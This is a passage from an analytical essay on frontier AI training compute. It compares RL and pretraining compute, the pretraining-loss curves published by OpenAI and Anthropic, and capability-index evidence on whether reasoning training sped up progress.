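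Suppose a lab spends 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and 10²⁴ on RL, using chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Pretraining at a third of the peak takes 8.3 million GPU-hours, and RL at a tenth of the peak takes 2.8 million. RL then makes up 9% of the FLOP but 25% of the GPU-hours. The share of GPU-hours is a better guide to what the lab gave up, because a chip that is waiting for memory can't be used for pretraining. The FLOP share is the right one to compare with estimates such as those for GPT-4.

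This ambiguity affects the best-known disclosure. At Grok 4's launch in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which the model's RL compute was about equal to its pretraining compute, and described RL "at pretraining scale". The chart had no units. If xAI counted GPU-hours and its chips ran at the speeds in the example above, RL would have supplied about 23% of the FLOP instead of half, and pretraining would have been larger than an even split implies.

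DeepSeek has published more exact figures. Its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 reports 147,000 GPU-hours for RL and the preparation of example data, at a cost of about $294,000. Pretraining the base model, V3, had taken 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip, so R1's additional training used about 5.5% as many. This casts doubt on Epoch AI's earlier estimate that R1's RL stage used 20% as much compute as pretraining. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and to do a fifth of that in 147,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have had to exceed its peak speed for standard 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips ran as fast as they did in pretraining, the share would be 5.5% in FLOP as well, but RL probably ran slower, which would make the share smaller. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would have taken about five months to match pretraining from a starting share of 5%,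 compared with less than three months from 20%.

DeepSeek expanded RL much more slowly than that. Its V3.2 technical report, from December 2025, puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. That is at least a doubling since R1, eleven months earlier, whereas tenfold growth every four months would have multiplied RL compute more than 500 times. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than the American labs, so its pace may not be typical.

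Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported much higher shares. It said in February 2026 that post-training for its Composer 1.5 model had used more compute than the base model's pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor employee said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute. The rest included RL and further pretraining on code. A developer can therefore productively use more compute for later training than for pretraining. But Cursor did not pay for Kimi's pretraining, so it faced a different choice from a lab deciding how large a base model to train.

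Only assumptions are available for OpenAI. In its 2024 accounts, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training behind the o-series reasoning models used 1% to 30% as much compute as the base model. Combined with the range for GPT-4o, this puts the additional training between 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 150-fold range.

### Anthropic's 10²⁶ statement

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. backslashN reports that he later clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL.

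A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is about five times GPT-4's compute and at the very bottom of the range for GPT-4.5. Most Claude models of 2026 therefore probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had trained two years earlier, even though they comfortably outperform it. Epoch found in 2025 that leading models needed only modestly more compute than GPT-4, and this was still true of at least some models in 2026.

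However, "most" allows for exceptions, which may be the models that matter here. Anthropic releases smaller models such as Haiku and Sonnet alongside its flagships, so most of its models could fall below the ceiling even if every flagship exceeded it. McCandlish's remark about the frontier rules out every flagship having done so. Still, Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, having used more compute, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too.

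The statement also showed how far off an informed outsider's estimate could be. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and used 120 training tokens per parameter, for a total of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, he revised this to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, for a total of about 7 × 10²⁵. Part of the difference arose because his first estimate assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which chips perform at least twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit arithmetic, so the two totals are not quite in the same unit. An error of around fourfold is as large as several of the differences in the table of training runs.

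Even with exact figures, a model's compute total would depend on where its training run begins and ends. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining a model after its first release, so several products share one long run. He also thinks Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5. Epoch AI notes that when a large model generates synthetic training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the large model's compute. A model's own training can therefore use less than 10²⁶ FLOP and still depend on a larger run.

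Anthropic attributes the low totals to better algorithms. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so fast that a run's total compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than its pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need so much of it.

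Anthropic had reasons to publicise this ceiling. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models. Anthropic had been arguing since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, and low totals help justify that change. They also make the company look efficient. On the other hand, according to IT之家, McCandlish thinks a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers and that the disclosure hurt the company competitively. These considerations give little reason to doubt the ceiling itself.

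### What the spending implies about motive

By 2026, cost alone no longer explains why a well-funded lab would keep its training runs small. At $2 per H100-hour and a third of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $170 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A run ten times as large would cost about 17% of that quarter's spending, which is affordable but a serious commitment, especially for a lab that also has customers to serve.

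OpenAI's position changed similarly during 2025. The estimate that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would have used half of its GPUs assumed a stock of around 500,000 at the start of the year. Epoch AI later calculated that the power capacity OpenAI disclosed was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. On the assumptions used here for GPT-4.5, a three-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 390,000 H100s, less than a quarter of that total. A chip shortage is therefore a good explanation for the size of GPT-5 but a weaker one for any small run that started in 2026, although OpenAI may not have had enough of its chips in one place.

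Development budgets grew while flagship runs did not, which moderately favours the view that labs chose to put compute elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about why they did so, because OpenAI, xAI and Meta had each attempted an unusually large run and none of the resulting models took a clear lead.

The dates also don't show whether pretraining slowed because labs moved compute to reinforcement learning and inference. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. OpenAI announced o1 that September, so it could judge its largest base model and its new reinforcement learning alternative at about the same time.

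A breakdown of the experiments would help more than better estimates of the final runs. The billions of dollars OpenAI spent on R&D compute could have paid for small tests of RL methods, searches for better pretraining data, or a large pretraining run whose model disappointed the company and was never released. Spending on RL tests would support the allocation explanation and a disappointing pretraining run would support the limit explanation, but both appear in the accounts as the same expense.

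## What the labs' published pretraining losses show

Until late 2026, outsiders could estimate how much compute a lab had used to train a closed model, but they had no direct measure of how good the resulting base model was. On 22 November, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Kaplan replied with those of Anthropic's models back to Claude 1.

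Both were writing about how to pace AI development, and Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss. A steep recent fall in loss strengthens the case for such limits, so OpenAI had some reason to draw attention to 2026. But it had no obvious reason to understate its progress from 2023 to 2025, and Pachocki accepted that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

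### What each lab measured

OpenAI tested its base models on one fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. Anthropic also used its own code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. A lab can keep its private code out of the training data more reliably than it can web text, which is often copied across sites. But the two labs used different test sets, so their absolute losses aren't comparable.

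The earliest models show how misleading such a comparison would be. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and Claude 1 has a loss of 0.313. Taken at face value, these losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, while Claude 1 gave it 73%. The two models came out within months of each other and the real difference between them was not that large, so the gap must come mostly from the tests. The code Anthropic tested on may be more repetitive, or it may divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, which would shrink every figure several-fold.

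According to oaoage, Kaplan advises comparing only the slopes. But a change of unit that shrinks the losses also shrinks their slope by the same factor, so it is safer to compare each lab's recent slope with its own earlier slope.

Perplexity is another way to express the same measurement. It is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^L

GPT-4's loss of 0.91 gives a perplexity of 2.48, which means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.48 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, which gives a perplexity of 2.14. The typical probability of the correct token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

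That gain, over more than three years of work, is larger than it may look, because much of any program is easy to predict. Suppose both models predict 80% of the tokens, such as brackets and repeated names, almost perfectly. All the loss then comes from the other 20%, where the average is 4.55 for GPT-4 and 3.81 for GPT-6.2 Astra. On those tokens, the typical probability of the correct token doubles, from about 1.1% to 2.2%.

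### OpenAI's curve

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of Pachocki's post, gives rounded losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. 机器之心 gives losses for several later models to three decimal places. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) describes roughly where the points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 lie.

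| Model | Release | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 |

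Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely improved in OpenAI's main models for almost three years. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with clearly lower loss than GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but OpenAI's releases later in 2025 went back to about GPT-4's level. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, by Mowshowitz's reading. Loss fell by about 0.15 in less than a year between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and roughly three quarters of that drop came after GPT-5.5.

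The flat part of the chart probably represents fewer pretraining runs than it has points. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, most likely because OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model or a very similar one. The loss for o3 differs by only 0.002. If all three share a base, the chart plots one pretraining run three times, at release dates spread over nearly a year.

Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. This is compatible with Raschka's view that pretraining never plateaued. GPT-4.5 and the 2026 models show that OpenAI could still lower its pretraining loss, and the other points show that for most of the period it released models without lowering it.

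### The size of the break in 2026

In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, plotted by release date. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take OpenAI nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one at the later rate.

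The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as about 4 to 10 times. The steeper slope comes only from models released since February 2026, and a few months of releases can bunch together by chance. METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit, which was the cautious choice because the model's loss of 0.732 would have made the recent slope even steeper.

The earlier slope depends heavily on GPT-3.5. A straight line through the table's losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.2 set equal to GPT-4, falls by about 0.02 a year, close to METR's figure. Without GPT-3.5, it falls by only about 0.003 a year. Most of the slow decline that METR found "from 2022 through 2025" therefore happened in one step, before GPT-4 came out. This means the decline in 2026 was more than seven times as fast as in the years when labs turned to RL.

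Broad capability scores did not speed up nearly as much as loss improved. This could mean that something is wrong with the loss figures, but METR suggested another explanation in a note on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a capability score can diverge from loss (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual research.

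### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses follow a different pattern. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 about a year later. The next three Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 both had 0.250, followed by Fable 5.1 with 0.248, Opus 5.5 with 0.243 and Fable 5.2 with 0.237. Anthropic also included three internal models from August, September and November, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. Kaplan confirms that the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest in use at the company.

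机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The figures it gives do not clearly support that for released models:

| Period | Models compared | Fall in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 0 | about 0 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | 0.029 | 0.025 |
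| April to November 2026 | Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| April to November 2026 | Mythos Preview to the internal model | 0.025 | 0.043 |

Apart from the eight flat months of the Sonnet models, Anthropic's loss fell at a similar rate throughout. The table dates Fable 5.2 by Anthropic's announcement in November. 机器之心 puts its release in September, which would raise the rate for the period ending with that model from 0.022 to about 0.031 a year. The rate roughly doubles in 2026 only if the last point is an internal model. That comparison is uneven because Anthropic had the internal model before releasing it, whereas Mythos Preview is dated by its announcement. The figure for the 14 months before Mythos Preview could also average out a change in the rate, such as loss staying flat for most of 2025 and dropping just before April 2026.

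机器之心 compares the gap of 0.012 between Fable 5.2 and the November internal model with Anthropic's entire improvement from mid-2024 to mid-2025. This suggests that Anthropic's loss was about 0.267 by mid-2025 and already falling again while OpenAI's main models remained near GPT-4's level.

This pattern does not fit an obstacle that stopped every lab from lowering its loss in 2025, but it is limited evidence. Part of Anthropic's early progress may have been catching up with a loss that OpenAI had reached in 2023, and nobody can check this from the charts because the test sets differ. Anthropic's curve also mixes model sizes. Claude 3 Opus was the largest model of its generation, but the flat months compare three mid-sized Sonnet models, so the curve does not show what a larger model would have achieved.

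### Whether the shape is an artefact

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Some known weaknesses of the measurement could exaggerate the fall in 2026, while others could make the earlier years look flatter than they were.

#### More code in the training data

A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at predicting anything else. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data as it turned to coding products, part of the recent fall in loss reflects a closer match between the training data and the test. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on datasets from different years. Because of this problem, they ruled out ranking the models by loss on one fixed dataset and used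 ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which gave noisier results.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is the best available test of this objection. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one of the three also did well on the others, and Ivanov concludes that testing on code "doesn't matter much".

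This is more reassuring about the general method than about OpenAI's chart. The 19 models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and large models predict every kind of text better than small ones. This difference in size alone would produce a strong correlation, which could hide a moderate shift towards code at one lab. Ivanov also found that losses on single datasets sometimes correlated less strongly than losses on the mixtures, and OpenAI used a single source.

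However, more code in the training data would have lowered the measured loss over time, so it cannot explain the flat stretch. If OpenAI was already adding code in 2024 and 2025, its general progress in pretraining was even slower than the chart suggests.

#### The small test set

OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data. But all the models were tested on the same code, so an unusually hard file raises every model's loss and largely cancels out in a comparison between two models. Random error is therefore a poor explanation for a fall of 0.15, but small differences, such as the 0.002 between o1 and o3, are too small to draw conclusions from.

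A small sample from one company's codebase could also be unrepresentative in a way that favours newer models. If much of the code dates from 2025 or 2026, it will use software libraries that were not in older models' training data. This would give newer models an advantage that comes only from the date of their data. Ivanov avoided this by choosing text more recent than any of the 19 models.

#### The change of tokenizer

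A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change.

The correction matters because the loss is an average per token. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer, and a model has an average loss of 0.91 on it, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a newer model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 910, but its average is 0.958, so it looks worse.

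If the new tokenizer shortened the files and OpenAI made no correction, the chart understates the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. With the invented 5% reduction above, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.859 under the old tokenizer, a substantial improvement on GPT-4. Of the listed objections, only this one could mean that the chart hides a real gain in pretraining at the start of the flat stretch. It applies to the period from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 only if OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

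#### Changes in the training recipe

Loss also depends on technical choices that have little effect on the finished product. Developers normally lower the loss towards the end of pretraining by reducing the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. In 机器之心's account, Kaplan warns that a developer under a loss limit could change that final phase, or add other training objectives, and report a higher loss without weakening the model after RL. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a highly capable model never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite.

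OpenAI probably didn't manipulate the old figures, because no loss limit existed when it trained these models. But it may have changed its recipe for ordinary reasons, and two models measured at different stages of that final phase would not be strictly comparable.

#### Release dates

METR plotted the losses by release date, but the delay between pretraining and release varies. GPT-4.5 probably came out about five months after OpenAI finished training it, so it would appear earlier on a chart of training dates.

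Progress looks faster when a lab shortens the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose a lab finishes two base models twelve months apart, releases the older one nine months after finishing it, and releases the newer one after three. The releases are then six months apart, and the slope on the chart is twice the true slope. OpenAI may well have shortened its delays in 2026, when competition was intense. But at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, a fall of 0.15 would take almost seven years, and no plausible change in delays could make that much progress appear to happen in one.

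Plotting models by release date distorts the flat stretch more. Each time OpenAI released a new reasoning model built on an old base model, the chart gained a point with the same loss but a later date. A model released in December 2025 may use a base model that OpenAI finished long before. Some of the apparent stagnation in 2025 could therefore reflect a delay in using new base models rather than a failure to train better ones.

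Together, these doubts make METR's sevenfold ratio an unreliable measure of how much faster pretraining improved. The basic shape of OpenAI's curve is still probably real. If progress had actually been steady, the known biases would have to hide it for almost two years after the tokenizer changed and then exaggerate it, and they do not easily combine that way.

### Whether GPT-4.5 reached the loss its size implied

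GPT-4.5 is the only model in the flat period that outsiders estimate was a much larger pretraining run, so its loss is the most direct test of the limit explanation. It used between 5 and 25 times GPT-4's compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute should have reduced the loss from 0.91 to 0.81. The loss fell to 0.876, about a third of the expected improvement. Even five times the compute should have reduced it to 0.84.

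This looks like evidence that returns had fallen, but the calculation leaves out the irreducible loss, or floor. KIberblick lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. With a floor, the predicted loss of a larger run is:

L = c + (L₀ − c) × k^(−0.05)

Here L₀ is the starting loss, c is the floor and k is the factor by which compute grows. If the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.60, GPT-4's loss was 0.31 above it. Ten times the compute would cut that gap to 0.276, for a total loss of 0.876, which is what GPT-4.5 achieved. If there is no floor, GPT-4.5's loss was much higher than predicted. The exponent is also uncertain, because the researchers measured it in 2020 on other text.

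With a floor that high, the same formula implies that OpenAI would have needed about 500,000 times GPT-4's compute to reach GPT-6.2 Astra's loss in 2026 through scale alone, compared with about 36 times if there is no floor. If GPT-4.5 landed on the old curve because the floor is high, better data or algorithms must account for most of the later fall in loss.

The drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 allows a rough check that doesn't require a scaling exponent. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's compute. If it was a hundredth of GPT-4's, as GPT-3's roughly was, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 0.04, and GPT-4.5's improvement of 0.034 was close to normal for a run ten times the size of GPT-4's. If it was a tenth, a tenfold increase lowered the loss by about 0.08, and GPT-4.5's improvement was less than half that. GPT-4.5 should also have benefited from newer algorithms,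 so its result looks somewhat weaker in either case.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss in advance and probably did the same for GPT-4.5. If so, it could tell whether the larger run fell short by comparing that forecast with the actual loss.

### What the flat stretch can show

The base models of OpenAI's main products stayed at GPT-4's loss through 2025, as one would expect if OpenAI did not put more compute into them. The published losses also fit the estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, and the near-identical figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that OpenAI often improved its products without a new base model. Pachocki's account of the milestones supports this too. In KIberblick's summary, chain-of-thought reasoning became useful at GPT-4's loss, and OpenAI's reasoning models started from that level. Once its base models were good enough for RL to work, OpenAI had less need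 to improve them immediately.

Pretraining could even be making good progress while the loss stays flat. If a lab learns to reach the same loss with a smaller model, it can use the improvement to get lower costs instead of a lower loss. GPT-4o was much cheaper to run than GPT-4 and had a slightly lower loss.

But the chart would look the same if OpenAI had tried larger runs and shelved the results. Suppose that in early 2025 it trained a base model with three times GPT-4.5's compute, but the loss fell only to 0.87, too small an improvement to justify the cost of serving the model. OpenAI would not have released that model, so it would not appear on the chart.

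The losses are evidence against the strongest version of the limit explanation, that larger runs no longer lowered the loss at all. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models around it. OpenAI then chose to release GPT-5.2 with a higher loss, which was a decision about allocation because it already had a better base model. Poor returns may have forced that decision, however, if the lower loss improved GPT-4.5's abilities too little to justify the cost of running such a large model. The loss figures can't rule this out, because they measure how well a model predicts code and not how much the improvement is worth.

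## Capability gains with pretraining held fixed

Alongside the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models, Kaplan published their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, and added scores for OpenAI's released models. Several of these models have almost the same pretraining loss but very different scores, so something other than better pretraining probably made some of them more capable.

### What a point on the index means

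A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale. Their method, which underlies both Epoch AI's public index and Anthropic's version, estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. It then predicts the model's score on the benchmark:

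expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method estimates the values that best fit all the known results. Models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks, because a model tested on two benchmarks lets the method compare models tested on only one of them.

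On a benchmark with a difficulty of 137 and a slope of 0.3, a model at 127 would score about 5%, a model at 137 would score 50%, and a model at 149 would score 97%. On a far harder benchmark, all three would score close to zero, so nobody could tell them apart.

Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In one of Epoch's examples, GPT-5 nano, which scored 138.8, solved 8% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while a version of GPT-5 mini that scored three points higher solved 19%. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point difference roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

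Anthropic's version of the index combines public benchmarks with the company's own, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, so its scores differ slightly from the public ones. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 and o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. Anthropic's scores are 142.5 and 149. A gap of one or two points between models is weak evidence of a difference in capability.

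### Two ways to improve on GPT-4o

机器之心 gives the fullest account of the pairs. As before, losses are comparable only within one company.

| Model | Trained to reason | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | yes | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | no | 0.279 | 132.9 |
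| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI trained o3 to reason while keeping pretraining loss almost the same as GPT-4o's, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run and no reasoning training, gained 10 points. By Epoch's rule of thumb, these gains correspond to about a twentyfold and a fourfold increase in time horizon, respectively. o3 therefore scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a worse base model. Kaplan uses this comparison to criticise limits based on loss alone, since such a limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

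Reasoning training probably also took much less compute. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the extra training behind OpenAI's reasoning models took at most 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5 used at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP more than GPT-4o, taking the low estimate for GPT-4.5 and the high one for GPT-4o. Even on these figures, which are the least favourable to RL, the 22-point gain from reasoning training works out to about 15 points per 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 2 for the 10-point gain from GPT-4.5. The comparison leaves out the compute used for failed experiments and for generating longer answers.

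Still, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which came out nine months earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best score among models without reasoning training rose by about 6 points a year, so on the face of it OpenAI beat that pace by a wide margin. The people who found GPT-4.5 disappointing were comparing it with what they expected from its size, or with reasoning models released in the meantime.

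The most useful model for this question would be GPT-4.5 with o3's reasoning training, which OpenAI never released. If the two gains added up, it would have scored about 159, compared with the 154 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored on the public index in November 2025. A score near 159 would mean that the larger base model still added 10 points after RL, and that cost or time stopped OpenAI from using it. A score near 150 would mean that RL had made most of the extra pretraining redundant. The score could also be well above 159, because RL may work better on a stronger base.

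### What else changed between the models

OpenAI had 11 months between GPT-4o and o3 to improve its fine-tuning examples, its training on human preferences and its models' use of tools. Some of the 22 points must come from that work rather than from reasoning.

The Sonnet models give a rough idea of how much ordinary post-training contributed. Claude 3.6 Sonnet had the same loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was not trained to reason, but it came out four months later and scored 2.9 points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, added another 7.6 points four months after that. If OpenAI's ordinary post-training improved as fast as Anthropic's did between the first two models, it would have added about 8 points by the time of o3, leaving about 14 for reasoning.

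The same correction reduces GPT-4.5's gain more. Nine months of ordinary post-training at that pace would account for 6 or 7 of its 10 points, leaving 3 or 4 for a pretraining run that used many times GPT-4o's compute. The estimate of 6 or 7 points is crude, because it extrapolates from one pair of models at another company. It is probably also too high, since 2.9 points in four months is faster than the 6 points a year for all progress in models without reasoning training. Still, the correction favours the limit explanation and makes GPT-4.5's 10 points weaker evidence for the value of pretraining than they first appear.

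Test conditions also differed, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's models in their public ones. The table is therefore a poor guide to whether, say, o1 was better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This matters less for comparisons among OpenAI's models, where a larger problem is that o3 uses far more test-time compute than GPT-4o. Its advantage reflects both better training and longer reasoning.

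The choice of benchmarks may also favour RL. Index-makers need tasks that a program can grade reliably, and RL is easiest on those same tasks. If GPT-4.5 wrote better prose or knew more obscure facts than o3, those strengths may have added little to its index score.

These problems don't cast doubt on the basic result. The gains at equal loss are too large to be explained by differences in benchmark choice, and they occur at both companies. They also continued after pretraining picked up. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174.6, which is 4.7 points more than Fable 5, with a loss only 0.002 lower. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 with a loss of 0.243, while an internal Anthropic model from August 2026 scored 175.8 with a lower loss of 0.238. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, even Pachocki, who proposed loss as a common measure, concedes that techniques such as chain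 of thought can greatly improve performance without lowering the loss.

### A larger sample of open models

Seven models from two companies are a small sample. Ivanov asked the same question of the 19 open-weight reasoning models whose losses he had measured, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's public index score from two things, the loss of its base model and its release date:

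score = constant − m × loss + n × years

The coefficient n is the yearly gain among models whose base models are equally good. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was about 52% as fast as overall progress (interval: 35% to 75%).

All 19 models are reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the initial gain from training models to reason. It covers gains from later changes, such as more RL, better training tasks and longer answers. Some of these gains may come from imitation, since developers of open models can train on the output of stronger closed ones. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

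If 6.9 of the 13.3 points a year came at fixed loss, the remaining 6.4 or so came with better base models. Developers of open models were therefore still gaining from improvements in pretraining during 2025 and 2026, although lower loss can come from better data and algorithms as well as from larger runs.

### Whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived

If RL offered unusually good returns, overall progress should have accelerated when labs began using it heavily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such an acceleration in four measures: the public index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

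The researchers compared eight trend shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. They fitted each to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Testing predictions matters because a flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly. They also prepared the data in four ways, such as keeping only record-setting models or keeping all the main releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

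Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the data best overall. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the study gives good evidence that progress sped up but cannot establish the new rate precisely.

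WeirdML was the exception, and one straight line fitted its results best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted conditions. The researchers also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Part of the gain from RL was therefore probably specific to those subjects.

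The study also cannot separate the effects of spending more on inference, using more RL and having models write out their reasoning, because labs began doing all three within a few months. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed the acceleration in its index in April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, and the acceleration in METR's time horizon in October. These dates are imprecise because only a few models set records in any one year, but the April date leaves open the possibility that something other than reasoning training contributed.

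In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum comment from late 2026, nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but only in late 2025. A change in the benchmarks should have affected both companies at about the same time. The separate dates fit better with nostalgebraist's suggestion that each company sped up when it began large-scale RL. This explanation fits OpenAI well because the loss of its main models was flat. It is harder to tell for Anthropic, whose pretraining loss was falling by then.

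RL may have given OpenAI roughly the capability gain that previously came from a much larger pretraining run. Epoch AI calculates that the time horizon METR measures for models grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4 took about a hundred times more training compute than GPT-3, while GPT-5 took less than 25 times more than GPT-4.

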